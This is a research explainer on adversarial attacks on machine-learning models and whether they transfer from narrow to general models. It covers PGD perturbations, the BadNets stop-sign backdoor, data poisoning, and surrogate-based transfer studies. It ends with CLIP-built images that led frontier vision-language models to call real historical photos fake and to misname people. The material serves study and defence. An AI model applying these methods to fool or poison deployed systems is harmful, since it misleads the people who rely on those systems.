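# Do adversarial attacks on narrow machine-learning models fail against more general ones?

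## What is an adversarial attack, and what would it mean for generality to defeat one?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by tampering with the data it learns from or with the inputs it receives once trained. The practice is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. Most of the attention came after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google found that changes too small to see could make an image-recognition network mislabel a photograph.

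Models have since become far larger and broader, and some people hope that this weakness is limited to narrow or immature systems and will fade by itself. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes this hope and disputes it. Whether the hope is right depends a good deal on which attack is meant and on what "general" means.

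An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known attack on a trained model comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a picture of a panda by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into categories, changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

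Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, tampered with a training set of street signs by pasting a small yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto pictures of stop signs and relabelling them as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this set classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unaltered data, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering. When Gu and colleagues stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

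This is data poisoning, and here it creates a backdoor, which is a bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose, in this case the yellow square. The trigger can be almost anything, because the network has learned to respond to it. Someone attacking an honestly trained network must instead search for a pattern that happens to work.

### How the search works

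For images the search has an exact statement. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and θ the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is large when the model gives the correct label little probability. The attacker looks for a new image x′ that

maximises L(θ, x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by at most 8. The attack keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, reversing training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. "It's fighting machine learning with machine learning," Battista Biggio, who published an early attack of this sort in 2013, told Communications of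 the ACM.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name comes from optimisation, where one usually descends the gradient, but here the attacker climbs it. PGD has three steps.

1. Follow the gradient. The attacker computes, for every pixel value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the value by a small step α in whichever direction raises it.
2. Clip to the budget. Any value that has strayed further than ε from the original goes back to the limit.
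3. Repeat from the new image, with a freshly computed gradient.

In symbols, each round sets x′ to clip(x′ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y))). Suppose a pixel starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size α of 2. If the gradient at this pixel stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stops because 130 would exceed the budget. If changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient's sign at this pixel, the value comes back down. The panda attack was the one-step version, which uses the whole budget at once. Carlini and Wagner note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the one-step method is designed for speed, and that several smaller steps give better results.

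PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that some isolated, far worse image might exist. A successful attack therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker did not search hard enough. According to NIST, the field has a history of publishing defences after weak tests and then seeing stronger attacks break them. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The attack success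 rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, depends on how hard and how often the attacker tried.

An untargeted attack, such as the one on the panda, aims for any wrong answer, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, t. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the targeted attack as minimising L(θ, x′, t) within the same budget, which moves the image toward t rather than just away from the right label. Targeted attacks are harder, since every targeted success also counts as an untargeted one.

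Text has no natural equivalent of the 8/255 limit on how much an attacker may change each pixel. Someone attacking a chatbot may add a paragraph of nonsense or rephrase the whole request, and is seldom trying to cause a wrong label. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. In both cases, the attacker still searches for an input that makes the model fail, but with looser limits on what they may change.

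### Worst case and average case

Fog over a stop sign can make a vision system misread it, and so can a few black and white stickers if someone has calculated where to put them. A system that copes with fog shows natural robustness, which means good performance on unusual or corrupted inputs that nobody optimised against it. Coping with the stickers takes adversarial robustness, which means good performance on the worst inputs an attacker can find within the budget.

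Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, formally distinguish natural robustness from adversarial robustness. Natural robustness is a model's average accuracy over corruptions drawn as often as they occur in the world, while adversarial robustness is its minimum accuracy over all changes within the budget. Their benchmark measures the average with 15 types of corruption, including snow, frost, blur and camera noise, each at five levels of severity.

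A toy calculation shows that a model can be barely affected by random noise and still be very vulnerable to an attacker. Suppose a model scores an image by a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each value by 0.007, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.03, because the changes to different pixels mostly cancel out.

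Real networks behave in a similar way. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step method with a large budget to attack a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. When they trained such a network on digits with random noise added, the error under attack was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, so the noise made almost no difference. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacks made against it during training, brought the error down to 17.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that an adversarial defence could make a network considerably steadier under everyday disturbances even though attackers had already bypassed it. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack.

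Claims that general models are "more robust" often refer to natural robustness. A model that has seen photographs from every season and camera may well handle fog better, which would be useful but wouldn't show whether it resists adversarial stickers.

### What the attacker can see

PGD uses the model's gradient, which can't be computed without the weights. An attack made with access to the target's weights is called white-box, and one made without it is called black-box. NIST adds a gray-box category for attacks made with partial knowledge, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

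Companies do not publish the weights of many commercial models, so an attacker often uses a surrogate, a model they obtain or train themselves and whose gradients they can compute. They build an adversarial example on the surrogate and then send it to the target, the model they want to fool. If the example also fools the target, it has transferred. Papernot and colleagues used this method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) against an image classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online. They trained a surrogate using only the labels that the classifier returned for images they chose, and the classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples they built with the surrogate. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), they needed 800 queries to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google in the same way.

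An attacker who has the model's weights can do at least as well as one who doesn't, since they can always try the transferred example too. The success rate of transferred attacks alone is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the weights could achieve. Mądry and colleagues measured the difference on one classifier of small colour photographs, which they had hardened by adversarial training. Its accuracy was 64% against transferred attacks and 46% against white-box ones, so testing only transferred attacks would have made it look considerably safer than it was.

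### What "general" can mean

Generality here means the breadth of the tasks a model can do and of the data it has learned from. Researchers disagree about whether to treat it as a threshold or a scale. An influential taxonomy by Morris and colleagues sorts systems into "narrow" and "general" and rates their performance separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts. Their scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), runs from G.0, a system with no ability in any domain, to G.5, one that can do everything a human mind can. AlphaGo, which plays only Go, is at G.1, a Waymo self-driving car is at G.2, and ChatGPT-3.5 is at G.3.

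A scale suits the question about attacks better, because nobody has a G.5 system to test. What researchers can do is compare broader models with narrower ones. In practice, though, they often measure something else and let it stand in for breadth. Four quantities tend to run together:

- breadth of training, meaning how many kinds of data and task the model has learned from;
- size, usually the number of weights;
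- skill, or how well the model does a given task;
- length of reasoning, the amount of work a model does on a problem before it answers.

Generality is different from skill, model size and thinking time. AlphaGo is extremely skilled at Go but has almost no breadth. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same generality grade as ChatGPT-3.5, although they credit it with stronger reasoning. A developer can make a digit-recognition model ten times larger without teaching it anything except digits, and can let the same language model think for a second or an hour. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also distinguishes versatility from proficiency, and its definition requires both.

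In the models that companies release, however, all four have tended to rise from one generation to the next, and so has safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. NIST notes that developers have increasingly added protections against misuse as their systems have become more capable. If 60% of a set of jailbreaks work on an old chatbot and 10% work on its successor, the successor may be harder to fool because it is larger, because it was trained on a wider range of text, because it reasons about the request before answering, or because its developer trained it on those very jailbreaks. We can't tell which from the two percentages. Experiments that vary one factor and hold the rest fixed provide better evidence, such as those that compare models with the same training data but different sizes, or that vary how long a single model has to think.

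### Three claims in one hope

"General models will defeat adversarial attacks" bundles together at least three claims, and each needs its own test.

1. Attacks built on narrow models do not transfer to general ones.
2. General models resist direct attack better than narrow ones do.
3. Larger training sets dilute poisoned data, so that a given amount of poison does less harm.

Claims 1 and 2 are easy to confuse, but claim 1 can be true when claim 2 is false. Suppose that model N recognises ten kinds of animal and model G describes any photograph. An attacker with N's weights builds adversarial examples that fool N 95% of the time. The same images fool G 3% of the time, perhaps because G relies on quite different features of a picture, so claim 1 holds for this pair. The attacker then gets G's weights, runs PGD directly on G with the same budget, and fools it 95% of the time. Claim 2 is therefore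 false, because G is no more robust than N. The first attack rarely fooled G because it was made for N.

Claim 2 could also hold without claim 1. If the direct attack on G worked 60% of the time, G would be more robust than N, as claim 2 says, but images built on N could still fool it 50% of the time. Claim 2 would imply claim 1 only in a very strong form, in which no image within the budget fools G, including images built on N.

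There is some sign of a similar split in real measurements. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability. Scores for "static" adversarial robustness, which use a fixed set of difficult inputs, correlated closely with capability and training compute. The correlation was much weaker for "dynamic" robustness, where the attacker creates new attacks for each model. Fixed inputs differ somewhat from transferred attacks, and a correlation across released models has the problem of entangled causes described above. Still, a rising score on an old set of attacks is weak evidence for claim 2.

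Claim 3 concerns an attacker who may never touch the finished model's weights. It is appealing mostly because the same number of poisoned pictures makes up a smaller share of a larger training set. Six hundred are 10% of a set of 6,000 but 0.01% of a set of six million. Gu and colleagues found with handwritten digits that the backdoor became more reliable as the poisoned share grew, which suggests that a shrinking share should weaken it. But they varied the share within one small dataset, where a larger share also means more poisoned pictures, so their results don't show whether the share or the count matters. If the count matters, a larger training set offers no protection.

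## Why does an attack made for one model work on another?

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial images made for one model often fool models with a different design or separate training pictures, and that models fooled by the same image often agree on the wrong answer. This needs explaining because PGD follows the surrogate's gradient at every step and uses no information about the target, so its images could easily fool only the surrogate.

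In the two best-known explanations, an attack transfers because the models have something in common. If either is right, an attack built on a narrow model will fail against a general one only to the extent that the two have learned different things.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts with the weighted-sum classifier from the earlier toy calculation, in which many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in the score. With n pixels, weights of average size m and a change of ε per pixel, the score grows by εmn. For 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, it grows by 10. The limit on each pixel's change doesn't depend on the number of pixels, so an attacker can change the score more in a larger image.

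Suppose the attacker sends this image to a second model whose weights match the first model's in size but not always in sign. The change pushes the second model's output the way the attacker wants where the signs agree, and the opposite way where they differ. If a share p of the signs agree, the output moves by 10 × (2p − 1). That is 5 when three quarters of the signs agree, 2 when 60% agree, and 0 when half agree, as expected by chance. The attack therefore works on both models if their weights are similar, and a larger budget can compensate when they are less similar. At 60% agreement, the attacker needs five times the budget to move the output by 10.

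Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network behaves much like a single weighted sum, even though it isn't one. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer, though not the only one. When they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also altered digits to fool a deep network that reads all ten digits, then gave the altered digits to a linear classifier. When both models misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time, whereas random guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%. A third model, which responds only to images close to particular points, gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where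 both were wrong.

They also tested whether the weakness comes from quirks of individual networks, which averaging should cancel out. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and combined their answers. The combined model had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack was designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9% when it was designed against only one.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions within which the output is exactly linear. On a strict reading of the linear explanation, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found that they lay in different regions, and that a path in the direction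 of the attack crossed more region boundaries than a path in a random direction.

That result rules out the strict reading but not a looser one, because many small effects can still add up across several regions if the slopes don't change too much from one region to the next. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased the size of the change along the attack direction, the network's outputs changed almost linearly over long stretches.

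The larger gap in the linear explanation is that it gives little reason why two separately trained models should have similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues said only that a learning method that generalises will learn roughly the same weights from different samples of the same data.

### Faint patterns that both models learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain patterns that indicate what is in the picture but are too faint for people to notice. Separately trained models pick up the same patterns, and an attacker can easily overwrite them.

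They defined useful and robust features for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks, shifted so that its average is zero. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, because f then tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker has altered every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust.

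In Communications of the ACM, Ilyas gave a floppy ear as an example of a robust feature, since it still looks like a dog's ear after small pixel changes. A faint texture can also indicate "dog", but small changes can hide it or turn it into a texture typical of another class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor the ear over the texture.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by building a training set that looks mislabelled:

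1. They took an ordinary classifier and its training pictures.
2. For each picture they picked a new class at random.
3. They ran a targeted attack with a small budget, so that the classifier assigned the picture to the new class.
4. They gave the picture the new class as its label. A photograph of a dog, altered so that the classifier read it as a cat, went into the set as "cat".
5. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

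The labels in this set look random to a person. A classifier that relied on ears and tails would learn nothing from them, since a dog is as likely to be labeled "ship" as "dog". The new classifier still reached good accuracy on the ordinary photographs. It could only have learned from the faint changes, so those changes must resemble something found in real photographs of cats but not in those of ships.

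If any model trained to recognise cats is likely to learn the faint cat pattern, an attacker who plants that pattern using one model's gradient will fool others too. This also explains why models agree on the same wrong answer, because the planted pattern is associated with a particular class.

A companion experiment suggests that the weakness lies partly in the data. Ilyas and colleagues took a network hardened by adversarial training and rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features that this network used. To rebuild a picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal representation of it matched that of the original. An ordinary classifier trained on the rebuilt pictures was accurate and fairly robust. When they repeated the procedure with a network that had not been adversarially trained, the resulting classifier was accurate but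 had almost no robustness. Classifiers of a different design gave the same results.

The problem may not fade as models improve. The faint patterns help accuracy, so there is no obvious reason to expect a more capable classifier to stop using them. Consistent with this, Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that networks got worse at their task when the researchers filtered the finest detail out of the pictures, according to Communications of the ACM.

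The explanation is incomplete, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features and from which a new model cannot learn anything useful. Removing fine detail hasn't ended attacks either. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a defence that rebuilt each picture without the fine noise typical of adversarial examples. It worked until another team warped pictures on a larger scale. In the same article, Oscar Deniz of the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha blames current forms of machine learning rather than the data.

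*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in general, because Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from classifiers trained on labelled pictures, and it concludes that they are not. If the patterns are useful only to models trained that way, a model that learned from pictures by some other method might not share them, and attacks built on labelled-picture classifiers would transfer to it less well.

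### Attacks that fit the surrogate too closely

Both explanations imply that transfer should depend on how much two models are sensitive to the same changes. To measure this for a given picture, researchers compute each model's gradient, scale both gradients to length one, multiply them pixel by pixel and add up the products. The result is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. This is the deep-network version of counting how many weights agree in sign. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research which found that attacks are more likely to transfer between models whose gradients are positively aligned.

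Part of a surrogate model's gradient reflects what other models have also learned, and part is specific to the surrogate. PGD uses both. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data. Building the adversarial example corresponds to training, the surrogate to the training data, and the target models to the test data.

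Zhang and colleagues look for an altered image whose close neighbours also fool the surrogate, reasoning that an attack that depends on exact pixel values is unlikely to work on another model. Earlier methods checked either that the loss changes little within a small radius of the image or that the gradient stays small there. Zhang and colleagues found that an image can pass one check and still be close to a sharp change in the loss, so they combine the two. Their attack transferred better than six earlier methods, including against a commercial image service run by Baidu.

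A measured transfer rate depends on the attack method as well as on the models. A low rate may mean that the two models have little in common, or only that the attack fitted its surrogate too closely.

### Small surrogates against large targets

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested whether attacks built on small networks fool larger ones. They assembled 36 network designs, each in an ordinary version and a version hardened by adversarial training. All the networks sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The four surrogates, the networks used to build the attacks, have between 3.5 and 8.1 million weights, and most of the eight targets have more than 60 million.

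The attack was a variant of PGD that transfers better. At each step, it averages the surrogate's gradient over copies of the image that brighten gradually from black to the original, which picks out the parts of the image that matter most to the answer. It also carries forward some of the direction of previous steps. The perturbation was limited to 16/255, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

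The ordinary targets averaged about 78% accuracy on 2,000 unaltered photographs. Attacks made using the ordinary small surrogates reduced this to 32.9%. These attacks were especially effective when the surrogate was a smaller model from the target's family. Attacks made using EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million weights, cut the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, which has 66.7 million, from 76.2% to 14.4%.

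We can look at size more closely in the results for individual targets. The last column below shows each target's average accuracy under attacks from the four ordinary surrogates, calculated from Awad and colleagues' measurements.

| Target (ordinary training) | Weights, in millions | Accuracy before attack | Average accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.5 | 73.1% | 17.9% |
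| DenseNet201 | 20.2 | 74.8% | 21.2% |
| ResNet152 | 60.4 | 72.8% | 24.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 86.6 | 83.8% | 47.8% |
| ResNetRS152 | 86.8 | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| NASNetLarge | 88.9 | 80.6% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 84.4% | 51.5% |

Larger target networks were more robust. The smallest kept about a quarter of its original accuracy and the largest about three fifths, so higher starting accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. This is some support for the claim that attacks built on weaker models are less effective against stronger ones.

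This is weak support, however, because size is confounded with other differences among the targets. The two smallest targets have close relatives among the surrogates. DenseNet201 is an enlarged DenseNet121, and MobileNetV3 borrows parts of its design from EfficientNet, as Awad and colleagues note. Attacks made on surrogates with less than a tenth of the largest target's weights still spoiled about a third of its answers.

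The comparison also provides little evidence about generality, because all of these networks do the same job on the same kind of picture. They differ in size, design and accuracy but hardly at all in breadth. If transfer comes from patterns in the data, shared training data may matter more than size, and a vision-language model would be a harder test because it learns from much broader material.

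### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Most of the networks in the table are convolutional. They scan a picture with small filters, so their early layers process only small areas at a time. A vision transformer (the "ViT" in ViT-Base/16) cuts the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer. If the two designs learned different patterns, an attack made for one should work poorly on the other.

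In measurements by Awad and colleagues, attacks made on ordinary convolutional networks partly failed against a transformer. They left it with 52% accuracy, compared with an average of 27% for other convolutional networks. Attacks made on a small transformer left the convolutional targets with 41%, so the transformer was somewhat harder to attack from outside its own family than the convolutional networks were.

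The asymmetry is modest, and it rests on one transformer surrogate and one transformer target. It also reverses when both surrogate and target are adversarially trained. In that case, attacks made on convolutional surrogates left the transformer with 19% accuracy, while attacks made on the transformer surrogate left the convolutional targets with 24%. The barrier between the two designs evidently depends on how the networks were trained.

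How often an attack transfers also depends on the method used to make it. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) built attacks on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and tried them on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The earlier methods they tested succeeded between 15.7% and 49.5% of the time, while their own method succeeded 71.3% of the time.

The attack by Shaar and colleagues alters a compressed code for a photograph instead of its pixels. Part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, compresses the photograph into this short code and can turn a code back into a picture. Small changes to the code tend to produce smooth, broad changes in the picture rather than fine noise, and Shaar and colleagues argue that different model designs are more likely to share a sensitivity to broad changes. The attack also randomly resizes and crops the picture at every step, so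 that it doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels.

The comparison with earlier methods is not quite even. The code has no simple pixel limit, so the new attack penalizes changes above 16/255 but does not forbid them. All three surrogates were convolutional, so the study did not test whether attacks made for transformers work on convolutional networks.

The choice of surrogate made a large difference, and the simpler network worked better, which is unexpected if generality protects a model from attack. The same method reached 81.7% on ViT-B/16 with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and 93.7% with VGG-16, an older and simpler network. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simpler, more generic features that other networks also use. If so, an attacker may do better with a basic surrogate than with one about as sophisticated as the target.

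### The effect of a smaller budget

All the transfer rates so far come from tests that use a budget of 16/255 and count any wrong answer as a success. Wang and colleagues think this common test is too permissive. A change that large can damage what the picture shows, so several models may fail because the picture is worse, even if they share no hidden weakness.

They repeated the test under stricter conditions, using 500 photographs that every model had already classified correctly. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the targets were three ordinary networks of other designs. The table shows the average success rate on those targets for plain PGD and for OPS, which builds its attack on transformed copies of the image. OPS transferred best of the seven methods tested.

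| Test in Wang and colleagues | PGD | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, budget 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong answer, budget 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| One chosen wrong answer, budget 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| One chosen wrong answer, budget 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

At the smaller budget of 4/255, OPS still fooled its own surrogate 96.4% of the time when any wrong answer counted. Its success on other models fell, and it fooled the vision transformer in the test only 8.2% of the time.

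Distortion probably explains part of the drop but can't explain all of it. PGD fooled few of the targets with the same 16/255 budget as OPS, so the direction of the change must matter as well as its size. The linear explanation also predicts that transfer can fall steeply as the budget shrinks, even without distortion. Suppose each model's answer changes once its output moves by 2, and a budget of 16/255 moves the surrogate's output by 10 and the target's by 5. Both models fail. A quarter of that budget moves the outputs by 2.5 and 1.25, so only the surrogate fails. Two models that partly resemble each other can therefore show high transfer at one budget and hardly any at another, so a transfer rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

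### Whether hardened surrogates transfer better

Adversarial training is supposed to make a network rely less on faint patterns and more on the shapes people see. If everyone sees the same shapes, networks trained this way may resemble one another more than ordinary networks do, and attacks developed using one of them might then transfer unusually well.

Awad and colleagues found this. Against hardened targets, attacks made with ordinary surrogates left an average accuracy of 48.1%, while those made with hardened surrogates left only 13.2%. Target size had seemed to help before, but it made little difference against hardened surrogates, which left the eight hardened targets with average accuracies between 9% and 16%. Hardened surrogates also worked better against ordinary targets, leaving 26.6% accuracy compared with 32.9% for ordinary surrogates.

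To find out why, Awad and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture each network relied on. For a photograph of an ostrich, the hardened network relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied on feather texture and patches of background. They argue that an attack which disrupts the head and legs will hinder any network that recognises ostriches.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested nine attacks on 181 models and agreed only partly with Awad and colleagues. Both studies favor hardened surrogates for attacking hardened targets. On ImageNet, attacks built with ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of hardened targets by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for attacks built with a moderately hardened surrogate. Against ordinary targets, however, ordinary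 surrogates lowered accuracy by 33.2 points and the same hardened surrogate by only 8.2. These results suggest that an attacker should match the surrogate to the target, whereas Awad and colleagues would recommend a hardened surrogate in every case.

The most likely explanation is the perturbation budget. Awad and colleagues used 16/255, while Fenaux and colleagues used 4/255 on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues tested both. At 16/255, plain PGD attacks built on a hardened Swin-B network fooled ordinary targets 78.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for those built on an ordinary ResNet-50. At 4/255, transfer from hardened networks to ordinary ones was weak, at 5.6% between two ResNet-50s that differed only in training.

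This makes sense if a hardened network relies on large, visible features. Slightly adjusting each pixel isn't enough to change the look of an ostrich's head, so an attack aimed at the head has to make larger changes. Changes that large affect nearly every model, perhaps in part because they make the picture itself harder to recognise.

One result in Fenaux and colleagues' study supports the idea that the hardening itself makes these surrogates less effective for attacking other models. An attack called LGV first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which may undo some of its adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, LGV lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 89.5 percentage points even with the most robust hardened surrogate. With the same surrogate, the other eight attacks lowered accuracy by between 2 and 27 points.

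The two groups also used differently hardened networks. Awad and colleagues trained theirs against changes of only 2/255, so these may have been lightly hardened and closer to ordinary networks. However, the least robust surrogate that Fenaux and colleagues tried on ImageNet did no better against ordinary targets than the more robust ones, which counts against light hardening as the main cause. The same group also compared ten hardened CIFAR-10 surrogates and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and its success against other hardened models, though ten are too few to rule out a moderate relation.

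Both groups agree that hardened models are more vulnerable to attacks built on other hardened models than to attacks built on ordinary surrogates. Researchers usually built transfer attacks on ordinary surrogates alone, and Fenaux and colleagues point out that this makes hardened targets look safer than they are. On CIFAR-10, the best attack from ordinary surrogates lowered hardened targets' accuracy by 4.6 points, while the best attack from a hardened surrogate lowered it by 17.2. So the usual tests have probably overstated transfer between ordinary models, because they used a large budget, and understated it between hardened ones, because they used ordinary surrogates.

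Attacks with small perturbations rarely transfer between hardened classifiers. Wang and colleagues attacked four such classifiers using PGD at 4/255, and attacks made for one fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average. The rate is low partly because these classifiers are hard to fool at all. Even attackers with full access to the weights succeeded only 14% to 42% of the time.

Transfer was much stronger between purifiers, which are programs that clean up a picture before an ordinary classifier sees it. Wang and colleagues built an attack on one purifier and tested it on eight others, some of which blur or compress the picture while others rebuild it with an image generator. At 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, including one test with no purifier. They used the same classifier with every purifier, which must have helped. But an attack built on a simple blurring filter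 with that same classifier got past DiffPure, one of the stronger purifiers, only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the original attack.

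## Can small models be used to make general-purpose models misread an input?

The networks in those comparisons all sort photographs into fixed categories. A vision-language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can answer almost any written question about a picture. Developers commonly build one by joining a language model to an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the picture shows. In this design the language model receives the embedding instead of the pixels, so an attacker who can change the embedding may not need to know anything about the language model.

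Companies keep the weights of their best encoders secret, but anyone can download CLIP, a family of models that pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Developers train the two together on captioned pictures from the web, so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The embedding of a cat photo, for example, is close to that of the words "a photo of a cat" and far from that of "a photo of a ship". CLIP can match pictures with text but can't hold a conversation or reason about a scene, which makes it a good test of whether a weaker model can be used to fool a stronger one.

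### Matching an embedding

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used public CLIP encoders to attack much more capable models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. The attacker chooses a source picture x, which people will see, and a target t, which the model should respond to instead. The target can be another picture or a phrase. PGD then looks for an altered picture x′ that

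maximises Σ cos(f(x′), f(t)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f(x′) and f(t) are the embeddings of the altered picture and the target, cos is the cosine similarity used earlier to compare gradients, and the sum runs over several CLIP models. The attack makes the picture's embedding resemble the target's within the pixel budget, which was 8/255 in most tests. Zhang and colleagues ran 15,000 steps for each picture and randomly transformed it along the way, which helps the attack transfer.

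The attack uses no labels, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. If it transfers, the model answers as though it had received the target picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model can give a false answer while being honest and following all its rules, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this. Pictures designed to make a model break its rules transfer much less reliably. Zhang and colleagues chose an old, simple method to get a lower bound on what an attacker can do.

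### Historical photographs and famous faces

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the assassination of John F. Kennedy and Japan's surrender in 1945, and altered each to match the phrase "fake news". They asked each of six models five times per photograph whether the picture was authentic, and counted how often each model answered that the event was fake.

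They also took photographs of ten public figures, including Jackie Chan and Taylor Swift, and altered each one to match each of the other nine. They then asked four models who was in each of the 90 resulting pictures. They left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those models decline to identify people.

| Model | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
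|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Each rate for the historical photographs comes from 40 answers about only eight pictures, so the ranking of the models is rough. Still, the failures were spread across most of the photographs. For seven of the eight, every model answered "fake" at least once.

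Zhang and colleagues report no results for the unaltered versions of these photographs. The models probably recognise the moon landing as real, so I doubt this omission matters much by itself.

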